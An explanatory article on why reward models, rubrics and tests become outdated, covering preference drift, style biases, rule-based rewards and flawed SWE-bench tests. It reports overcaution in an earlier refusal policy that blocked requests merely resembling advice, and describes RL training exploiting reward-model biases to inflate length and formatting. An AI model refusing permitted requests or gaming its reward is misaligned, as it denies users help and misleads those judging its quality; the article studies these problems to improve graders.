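# Outdated graders: why reward models and rubrics keep rewarding old styles, and how versioning helps

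## What are rubrics, graders and reward models, and how do they become outdated?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to score the quality of responses. Much of modern training consists of pushing a model toward responses that score well, and after training, developers use scores to tell whether the new model is better than the old one. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so at scale developers use a grader, which is software that takes a model's output and returns a score. A grader may be a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between responses; an LLM judge, which is a language model with scoring instructions, usually a rubric (a written list of criteria with points attached); or an automatic test.

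Every grader fixes a standard at the time it is made. Its scores follow from the choices labellers made or the rubric someone wrote, until somebody revises them. People may since have tired of long answers, bulleted lists and refusals that open with an apology, but the grader will keep awarding points for them. A grader is outdated when it has stayed the same while the wanted behaviour, or the outputs it has to score, have changed. Versioning is an attempt to manage this problem the way programmers manage software. Each edition of a grader gets a date and a number, nobody alters it afterwards, and a new edition replaces it when the standard changes.

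### What the scores are for

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and good responses, then adjust the model to make it more likely to produce those responses. A grader may help pick the examples, but it doesn't score the model's own responses during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model has no correct answer to copy, so it can learn any bias in the grader, sensible or not.

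The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* contrasts this with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a deterministic check such as whether a program passes its test cases. Rubrics have become a middle option for tasks like medical advice or essay writing, where no program can check the answer but people can still say what a good one contains.

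The same grader can also be used to evaluate models. OpenAI's *Graders*, a page of developer documentation, describes one family of graders for both evaluation and fine-tuning, though OpenAI is now retiring the feature. An outdated grader used only for evaluation ranks the wrong model first but leaves the models unchanged. If it supplies the reward during training, it teaches a model to produce more of the old style, and that model may then be released to users.

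An experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluation with rubrics, gives some idea of how quickly that can happen. *Autorubric* used its evaluation score as a training reward on 402 instruction-following prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria. The mean training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Criteria about style, phrasing and format showed the largest gains, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. The experiment was small, and there is no sign that its style criteria were outdated. But if training improves form most readily, it is a bad idea to leave outdated criteria about form in a reward.

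### Reward models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a reward model. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two possible responses at each step and chose the more helpful one. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its scores became the reward for training the assistant. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so the standard was implicit in their choices and there was no written version to read.

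Most reward models turn choices into scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. The RLHF Book derives the formula by assuming that each response has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing through gives the sigmoid. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. This is why a 4 from one reward model need not mean the same as a 4 from another.

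A reward model is trained to give scores that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2023 three in four labellers preferred a bulleted answer to the same answer in plain paragraphs. The trained model would score the bulleted answer about 1.1 points higher, since sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75. If only one in four labellers preferred the bullets by 2026, the old model would still score them 1.1 points higher. Retraining on equal numbers of labels from both years would reduce the difference to zero, which matches neither year's preferences.

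The formula does not account for when a preference was recorded. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that the standard methods assume preferences stay the same over time, so they treat a real change of taste as noise in the labels and give old labels as much weight as new ones. Their own model lets the score depend on the time of the choice as well as on the response. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, does without a reward model and adjusts the trained model directly from the pairs of responses, but *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) counts it as vulnerable in the same way. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences can shift even during labelling, and that one number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty and much else. A reward model's score for a bulleted answer therefore does not show how much the bullets contributed.

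### Judges, rubrics and tests

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, not preference data of its own. In the common setups Wolfe lists, the judge compares two responses or scores a single response (from 1 to 5, for example), sometimes with a reference answer. Changing the standard means rewriting the instructions, which takes much less work than collecting thousands of new preference labels. But this doesn't remove the judge's own biases. For example, Wolfe notes that judges may score longer responses higher, whether or not the instructions mention length.

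The rubric is the part of the instructions that states what counts. The idea comes from schools and universities, and Han, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, ask four things of a rubric for language models: explicit criteria in ordinary language, an organised relation among them, a division into independent units, and criteria that different evaluators could check with the same result. To get a score, the judge decides for each criterion whether the response meets it, and a formula adds up the verdicts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as a weighted sum divided by the total weight:

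score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion, 0 if it does not, or a value in between if the rubric allows partial credit. Each w is the weight of that criterion. The division makes scores comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the same sum without the division.

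In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question and sorted them by importance. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A rubric's weights can therefore go out of date as well as its wording, because a criterion may still be right but count for too much. The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. This gave better results in their tests but makes it harder to see where a score came from. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the weighted sum remains the most common choice.

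The simplest grader is an automatic test. One of OpenAI's graders returns 1 if the output matches a reference string and 0 otherwise, and another runs Python code supplied by the developer. Gunjal and colleagues treat such a test as a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1. A test that checks the answer to a sum will almost never become outdated. For most other tasks, somebody had to decide in advance what counts as a pass, and that decision can become outdated.

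### Four changes that all go by the name of drift

Writers on this subject use "drift" for at least four different events, and only two of them make a grader outdated.

A grader sometimes becomes outdated because what people want has changed since it was built. Son and colleagues call this preference drift and attribute it to new information, a change in who answers the questions, or cultural trends. Policy changes can have the same effect. Wolfe quotes a remark that human data for safety training go out of date as a developer's guidelines evolve, which may happen because models have become more capable or users have begun to behave differently. A refusal that labellers once marked as exemplary may break the new guidelines.

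A grader can also become outdated when the outputs change but the wanted behaviour doesn't. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from τ2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. While working on a flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution, but the test counted it as a failure. The test's designers had not foreseen that answer, though what customers wanted had stayed the same. Changes in outputs can also make a grader less useful without causing a visible error. Once nearly every response meets a criterion, the criterion is saturated, and its points no longer separate better responses from worse ones.

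In a judge change, the grader itself gets new weights, a new prompt or new settings and scores the same response differently, even if nothing in the world has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) calls this judge drift, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) uses "version shift" for the case where only the weights change.

Finally, somebody may edit the rubric. If the edit is recorded with its author and date, it is the only one of the four events that nobody can mistake for an accident. People often edit a rubric because reading outputs has changed their idea of a good output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this change in a person's view criteria drift. It can happen weeks before anyone edits the rubric, or without any edit at all.

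Other terms in this subject are also used inconsistently. Anthropic counts human reviewers as graders, while OpenAI's documentation uses the word only for software, which is also the part that a developer can freeze and assign a version number. Bai and colleagues call the reward model a "preference model", and much of the literature calls the trained model a "policy". Wolfe calls any sufficiently detailed scoring prompt a rubric. "Drift" on its own can mean that the product has got worse, whether or not the grader is up to date. Anthropic recommends regression tests to catch this kind of drift, which Li calls system drift.

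### A worked example

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return an opened item. One system replies in the old style. It apologises for the inconvenience and covers every relevant point of the returns policy in a bulleted list, but gets the deadline wrong. Another system says in its first sentence that she can return the item, then gives the conditions and the correct deadline in plain prose.

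Version 1 of the shop's rubric was written when the shop's managers liked apologies and lists. It gives 1 point for an apology, 2 for a bulleted list, 2 for coverage and up to 5 for correctness. Version 2 drops the points for apologies and lists, and adds 2 points for answering in the first sentence.

| Criterion | Version 1, old-style answer | Version 1, direct answer | Version 2, old-style answer | Version 2, direct answer |
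|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| Bulleted list | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | – | – |
| Answer in the first sentence | – | – | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Coverage | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Correctness | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| **Total** | **8 of 10** | **7 of 10** | **5 of 9** | **9 of 9** |

The answer with the wrong deadline wins 8 to 7 under version 1 but loses 5 to 9 under version 2. Most of the change comes from deleting the criteria for the apology and the list. With those gone, and before the new criterion is added, that answer would already score 5 out of 7 and the other 7 out of 7.

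Version 1 gives three of its ten points for style, so a direct answer can never get more than 7, however good it is. An old-style answer with full coverage has 5 points before anyone checks whether it is true, and needs only 3 of the 5 points for correctness to score higher. The total also doesn't show which criteria an answer met. An answer with an apology, a list and full coverage but nothing correct in it gets 5 points, and so does an entirely correct answer that meets no other criterion. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) raise the general objection that summing fixed points can give quite different patterns of verdicts the same reward.

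If the shop uses version 1 as a reward and compares these two answers, training makes the old-style answer more likely and the direct one less likely. If it uses version 1 to choose between the two systems, it buys the wrong one. When it switches to version 2, the old-style answer's score falls from 0.80 to 0.56 even though the answer is the same. If a manager plots both scores on one line without noting the new rubric, the chatbot will seem to have gotten worse.

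## Why does a reward model keep rewarding a style people no longer want?

The shop in the example could stop rewarding bulleted lists by deleting a line from its rubric. But nobody can remove a reward model's preference for lists by hand, because it is spread over millions or billions of numerical parameters that also encode what the model learned about accuracy and tone.

Old labels teach a reward model to favour an old style, and training amplifies their effect. Style is easier to detect than quality, so the reward model learns it readily. Training on the reward model's scores then pushes the language model much further towards the style than any labeller asked for, and eventually towards responses so unlike the labelled ones that the scores become unreliable.

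### Old labels count as much as new ones

Most developers pool their preference data and train a single reward model on all of it, according to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026). *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examines one public collection of 700,000 response pairs that has been used to train several strong open reward models. Its sources include crowdworker choices that Bai and colleagues published in 2022 and a 2023 dataset labelled by GPT-4. Even when a dataset records the date of each choice, the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't use it.

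Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 900 old labels, of which 70% favour the longer answer, and 100 new ones, of which 30% do. Together, 660 of the 1,000 labels favour length. A reward model fitted to them gives a long answer 0.66 points more than a short one, since sigmoid(0.66) is about 0.66. On the new labels alone the difference would be −0.85, so the pooled model rewards length when most people now dislike it. The developer could count each old label for less:

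| Weight of each old label | Share favouring long answers | Reward gap | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | +0.66 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 49% | −0.04 | about 330 |
| 0.01 | 33% | −0.69 | about 120 |
| 0 | 30% | −0.85 | 100 |

At a weight of one tenth, the model is roughly indifferent to length, still far from the current −0.85. Smaller weights bring it closer to that value but leave less to learn from. The last column gives the number of equally weighted labels that would measure the share about as precisely. With only 100 labels, the true share could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%, and the gap from about −1.3 to −0.45. The reward model also has to learn more than length from these labels.

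Son and colleagues turn this kind of weighting into a training method, non-stationary DPO, which builds on direct preference optimisation. It starts from a Bradley-Terry formula with a date in it:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = sigmoid(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

The aim is to find the reward at the present time, T. The method makes no assumption about how preferences moved on the way there. It fits the present reward to all the labels, but multiplies each label's contribution to the training loss by

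γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label from the latest time step counts in full, one from 13 steps before that counts for about half, and one from 45 steps before for about a tenth. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. There is no separate reward model here, so r measures how much more likely the trained model makes a response than a fixed reference model does.

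Son and colleagues created the preference drift artificially in all their experiments. In one, they spread 10,000 training pairs over 100 time steps and switched the reward model that labelled them from PairRM to ArmoRM at step 51, 66 or 81. In another, they used survey answers on global issues and shifted gradually from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. In a third, they replaced helpfulness scores with safety scores. They then trained Llama 2 7B on each dataset and counted how many unseen pairs it ranked in line with the latest preferences.

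Ordinary DPO did worst when the change came late and affected nearly every pair, because few examples of the new preferences were available. In that case it trailed non-stationary DPO, which gives older labels less weight, by as much as 20 percentage points. With the survey answers, ordinary methods got about 55% of the pairs right and non-stationary DPO got more than 60%. Discounting older labels did not hurt performance when preferences had not changed. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference, so dates in a dataset are not enough if the training method gives old and new labels equal weight.

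It is unclear how much of this would apply to a real change of taste. In the experiment with two reward models, discounting helped only when the switch reversed the preference in more than 70% of the training pairs. A growing dislike of bullet points would presumably reverse far fewer. In the helpfulness-to-safety experiment with a sudden switch, the researchers set γ using the known date of the switch, but a developer would have to guess that date. A rough guess may be good enough, since accuracy in a small synthetic test stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97.

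The theory has a similar gap. Son and colleagues prove that error shrinks as labels accumulate even while preferences drift, but only for a simplified class of models and only when an upper limit on the total drift is known. Halving the bound on the error also takes about 16 times as many labels, compared with 4 times under the usual guarantees for stable preferences.

A more basic problem is that the discount depends only on a label's age, regardless of what the label was about. In 2023 a labeller may have rejected one answer because it got the returns deadline wrong and another because it had no bullet points. The first judgement is still valid, but the discount reduces the weight of both equally.

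### Style is an easy substitute for quality

A reward model learns whatever helps predict the labels. Finding bullet points is easier than checking whether a deadline is right, which requires knowledge of the policy. If answers with lists won more often in the data, for whatever reason, the model will learn to score lists higher.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common such shortcuts were in 2024. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the winners averaged 325 words and the losers 239. Both people and GPT-4 favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

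These averages don't prove that anyone was rewarding style, since the longer answers may also have been better. The researchers therefore took answers with a particular style feature, removed it and left the rest alone, which gave them 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased grader would choose the version with the feature about half the time. (Ties count as half a win in these results.)

| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
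|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as an LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

The graders are old now, but their differences are informative. FsfairX's biases largely match the patterns in the pooled 700,000 pairs it learned from. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. ArmoRM, which Son and colleagues used as a proxy for current human taste in one experiment, almost always scored the bold version higher.

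It takes very little data to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or about one pair in 700, the model chose the list 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it did so 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs that favored bold text raised the rate at which it chose bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs differed only in the list or bold text and always favored the version that had it, so ordinary old labels would probably have a weaker effect per pair. But a developer can't assume that a little leftover old data is harmless.

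Deleting every pair that contains the unwanted style works poorly. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their data that way, and the resulting reward model was worse at judging chat, safety and reasoning. They had more success with a model that scores quality and formatting separately. They trained the sum of the two scores to predict the labels, while penalising any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items, and encouraging that correlation in the formatting score. A developer can then use the quality score alone as the reward. The model's preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53% and its preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5%, with little or no loss of accuracy elsewhere.

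This only works for style features that somebody has thought to count, and it aims only to make the reward model neutral toward them. If people have come to dislike lists, a neutral reward model still doesn't match their preferences.

A shortcut may also have been reasonable when the reward model learned it, and it can become outdated even if people's tastes don't change. Perhaps the better models of 2023 used more headings and lists, so formatting was a sign of a better answer. Once every model formats its answers, formatting is no longer a sign of quality, but a reward model trained on the earlier data will keep rewarding it.

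### Training exaggerates the labellers' preference

The preference in the labels may be quite mild. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *HelpSteer3-Preference* how far training can take it. Their dataset has about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, who judged answers from 17 models. The researchers, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained what they call an English reward model on the general, science and coding comparisons. They then used it as the reward to train Llama 3.3 70B, and counted style features before and after. These are the averages per answer on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests:

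| Style feature | Preferred answers in the labels had | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 9–19% more | 3,020 | 10,203 |
| Headings | 120–193% more | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| Bold markers | 43–65% more | 5.5 | 20.1 |
| List items | 14–32% more | 10.2 | 23.7 |

Answers became between 238% and 279% longer on the three benchmarks used. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, the trained model gave the tune plus a guide to the notation, a list of software for playing it and tips on composing another.

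The longer of two answers tended to win in the labels, so the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. During reinforcement learning, the trained model therefore kept getting more reward as its answers grew. A model trained only to imitate the preferred answers would have written answers about as long as those. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, and note that the answers became far longer than any in the reward model's training data.

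The reward model was also less accurate when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. It was tested on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with one containing a deliberate error, so random guessing would score 50%. The model picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were concise, 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer, and 54.9% when the wrong answer also had headings, bold text and lists.

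Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons in other languages, where the preferred answers were only 3.6% longer than the rejected ones. After training with this reward model, a language model's answers on Arena Hard were 2.5% shorter. They had more than twice as many headings, which is consistent with the preferred answers having 263% more of them. But they had fewer bold markers, even though the preferred answers had 76.5% more, a wider gap than in the English data. Differences between preferred and rejected answers are therefore a useful warning, but they don't reliably predict what training will exaggerate.

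The long answers may not have been bad. The model trained with the English reward model got the best scores of the group on all three benchmarks, and its Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Wang and colleagues argue that users can easily skip what they don't need, and that beginners may welcome the explanations. However, they used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on at least one of the benchmarks, and it chose bold text 89.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the same bias in the judge.

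The English reward model was also new when Wang and colleagues used it, and its labels were recent. The experiment shows how training exaggerates a preference, whatever its age. If annotators liked slightly longer answers in 2024 and want slightly shorter ones now, a model trained this way on the 2024 preferences will be off by much more than the change in taste.

Some training methods exaggerate a style more than others. Zhang and colleagues compared offline training, where the reward model scores one fixed batch of answers, with online training, where it keeps scoring new answers as the trained model changes. Online training led to much more bold text and many more lists. After a first round on 20,000 prompts, the online model was about as biased toward this formatting as one trained offline on 60,000, and its bias grew in later rounds.

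### The trained model moves beyond the labelled answers

Labellers usually compare answers that the model gave before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then changes the model, so the reward model has to score answers of a kind that no labeller saw. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even an unlimited number of labels of the same kind cannot solve this.

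Their argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, so that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. Training therefore finds the best compromise for the answers in the dataset, but a different compromise would generally be best for the answers that the language model trained with it gives later. More labels on the old answers only bring the reward model closer to the compromise that is best for those answers.

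Suppose people like longer answers up to 300 words and dislike any length beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If the labelled answers run from 50 to 200 words, the model will learn to add points for each word. A million more labels in that range would only make its estimate of that bonus more precise, and it would still add the bonus for every word of an 800-word answer. Real reward models are far more flexible, but the argument holds as long as they can't match human judgement everywhere.

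The obvious solution is to collect fresh labels on the new answers. Since this is slow and expensive, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels and give more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write:

weight of a pair = (p_now(A) × p_now(B)) / (p_start(A) × p_start(B))

Here p_start is the probability of an answer under the model that wrote the labelled pairs, and p_now is its probability under the model being trained. If both answers have become twice as likely, the pair gets four times the weight. The researchers retrain the reward model with these weights, continue training the language model for a while, and repeat.

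They tested this on summaries of online posts and on short chatbot replies, and counted how often the trained model's output beat a reference answer. With Pythia 1B, a small open model, the win rate on summaries was 62.9% under standard training, 71.4% after one round of reweighting and 73.6% after two. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Chatbot replies improved less, for example from 66.1% to 69.5% with Qwen. No people took part in the evaluation. A larger reward model provided the labels and judged the final outputs. Another test on summaries, with GPT-4.1 nano as the labeller and judge, gave a similar result.

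The weights may explain only part of this. Raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 in the language-model experiments. A pair that had become a million times more likely therefore counted at most about 1.4% more than one whose likelihood hadn't changed. Standard training penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and the method also resets that starting point each round. In a single run on summaries, the reset alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so most of the gain came without any reweighting.

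The method also cannot correct for a change in people's preferences. The full formula for the weight includes the probability that people prefer A to B in both the numerator and the denominator. Ackermann and colleagues cancel the two terms, which is valid only if preferences are the same now as when the labellers made their choices. Reweighting by likelihood therefore corrects only for changed outputs, and a developer whose users' preferences have changed too would also need a correction such as Son and colleagues' discount.

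Wu and Choudhury (2025) prove a related result in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, which is about using a reward model on material that it has no labels for, such as text in another language. The model's error on the new material is at most its error on the old material plus an amount that grows with the statistical distance between the two. The actual error may be much smaller. The proof assumes that the same true preferences apply to the old and new material.

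### Evidence from old reward models and new preferences

Very little published evidence directly shows that reward models trained on older labels agree less with newer preferences. The closest is in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how developers repeatedly improved chatbots already in use. They trained a new reward model as each batch of preference data arrived, named it after the date of its latest batch, and tested each model on the others' data.

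On batches later than their own, the reward models correctly predicted people's choices about 55–60% of the time in one type of chat data and 50–55% in the other. Guessing would give 50%. The model dated 29 December 2024 scored 74.2% and 66.9% on its own batch. Changes in taste may explain little of this gap. A reward model will normally do better on a batch it was trained on, and the answers people compared may also have changed. Some of the batches are only about three months apart, which seems too short for a large change in what people want from a chatbot.

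*Moral Change or Noise?* comes closer to isolating a change in people. For participants whose preferences were unstable, models trained on their earlier answers made more errors on later ones in three of four settings. But these were individuals' moral choices, and whoever decides to revise a standard must still judge whether such changes are real or just inconsistency.

People's standards for chatbots seem to change. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Chatbot Arena voters judged unchanged models more harshly month after month for over a year. Returning voters showed the same trend, so an influx of fussier voters can't be the only reason. About four-fifths of the trend remained after the researchers accounted for how many votes each person had already cast. But the study measured how often voters rejected both answers as bad, so it doesn't show whether people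 had tired of long answers or lists in particular. It also didn't test any reward models.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that language models predict text less well the further its date is from the year of their training data, and concludes that the value of evaluation data should depend on its age. Preferences may age in the same way, but text can change because of new events and vocabulary while people's idea of a good answer stays the same.

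A clean test would be to have people label the same pairs of answers again a few years later, then compare the old reward model's choices with both sets of labels. Since the answers would be the same, any drop in agreement beyond the usual noise would have to come from the people labeling them. None of these studies ran this test on a reward model for chatbot answers.

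## Why do written rubrics and tests misjudge newer models?

Rubrics and tests are easier to correct than reward models, but they also become outdated. Someone has to notice that a line is wrong, and the line may have been right for years.

OpenAI redefined a good refusal between 2024 and 2025, so rules written for the old definition would mark down answers that fit the new one. Coding tests often accept only the fix one programmer wrote years ago and reject others that work just as well. A rubric can also list everything an answer should contain but give hardly any points for avoiding padding or mistakes. This imbalance matters much more once a model has learned to include everything on the list.

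### When developers redefine good behaviour

OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards to train models in how to respond to unsafe requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a policy that assigns one of three responses to each kind of request. The model should comply with safe requests. It should answer people who talk of harming themselves with a soft refusal, which expresses sympathy and gently encourages them to seek help. It should answer requests for criminal advice or hateful content with a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.

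The researchers break this policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgmental language. Rules then rank responses by which propositions are true. When a request calls for a hard refusal, a brief apologetic refusal is ideal, a judgmental one ranks lower, and a response with the forbidden material ranks last. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The grader multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score of an ordinary reward model, which in the main experiments had learned only from judgements of helpfulness:

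total reward = r(A) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A, and each φ is a probability. For a hard refusal there are 20 of these terms. Fifteen are for single propositions and five are for classes of response, such as "ideal", that combine several propositions. To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts. For each pair in which A ranks above B, they calculated a penalty:

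max(0, 1 + total(B) − total(A))

The penalty is zero only when the better response scores at least 1 point higher. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

People labelled only 518 responses for this grader, and they recorded whether each proposition was true, not whether the response was good. Those labels should last, since a response that contained an apology in 2024 still contains one. The rules that rank the responses can become outdated, but they are fairly easy to change. Mu and colleagues saw this as part of the method's appeal, and OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* presents quick rule updates as an advantage over human labels, which may need replacing when policies change. OpenAI has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

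Mu and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on safety labels that they describe as outdated. A language model trained with it never produced a hard refusal in the ideal style, but when the researchers added the rules to the same reward model, 75.2% of the hard refusals were ideal. A language model whose reward model was trained without safety labels also scored 0%, which weakens the evidence against old labels, since they may have taught nothing about the current style. Another limitation is that the researchers measured style with the same propositions they had used in training.

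A year later, OpenAI changed the behavior it trained its models for. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that a yes-or-no decision about each request suited early models such as GPT-4, but newer models can handle more nuance. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, a model refused anything that too closely resembled a request for advice or instructions. The new policy depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, so a model may now, for example, describe in general terms how car thieves work, as long as it gives no usable instructions.

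The reward for this behaviour is a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors, helpfulness and safety, run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a response within the policy, 0 for a serious violation and in between for a minor one. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. With invented numbers, a bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a refusal with useful alternatives might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and complete instructions for a bomb would score 1 × 0 = 0.

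Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with this reward, with o3, an earlier reasoning model that it had trained to refuse. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a language model grade four responses to each. GPT-5 Thinking was safe more often, by 9 percentage points on requests that could be innocent or harmful and by 10 on malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers trained another pair that differed only in safety training. In that pair, the new method made responses to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same elsewhere. It also raised the helpfulness of safe responses to malicious requests by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale.

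Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal the lowest score. The human evaluation is better evidence because the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

The same reply can be ideal under the 2024 rules and nearly worthless under the 2025 rubric:

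| Reply to a request the model shouldn't fulfil | 2024 rules for a hard refusal | 2025 helpfulness rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | Ideal | 1 of 4 |
| The same, plus general safety information | Not ideal | 2 of 4 |
| The same, plus concrete alternatives that serve the user's goal | Not ideal | 3 of 4 |

Under the 2024 rules, an ideal hard refusal has no additional content. As an example of a breach, Mu and colleagues give a refusal that goes on to offer information the user might find useful. A grader built on those rules would therefore mark down much of what OpenAI now trains its models to do. This is an inference, since neither paper reports running the old grader on the new model's responses. The size of the penalty would depend on the fitted weights. Mu and colleagues also used a simplified policy in their experiments rather than OpenAI's real one.

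*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a real case of a similar mistake. The researchers gave four models 100 unsafe prompts and had a small language model code each response as refusing, hedging or engaging. Anthropic's models tended to direct people to support services without plainly refusing. The small model coded these responses as engaging, even though they did not provide what the user had asked for, and this lowered the measured refusal rates. The researchers attributed the low rates to the classifier, not to unsafe behaviour. A separate category for such responses would help. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), for example, the judges can label a response as "safe partial compliance" as well as refusal or full compliance.

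### When a test accepts only one solution

Automatic tests can have this problem too, because many coding benchmarks reuse tests that a programmer wrote to check one particular fix.

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model gets a report and the code from before the repair, and its fix must pass hidden tests. Most of these tests come from the change that originally fixed the bug. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and released 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

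In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

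One bug report was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the report doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses any other name fails them. Another task comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% figure comes only from problems that models often failed, where bad tests are most likely to turn up. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound.

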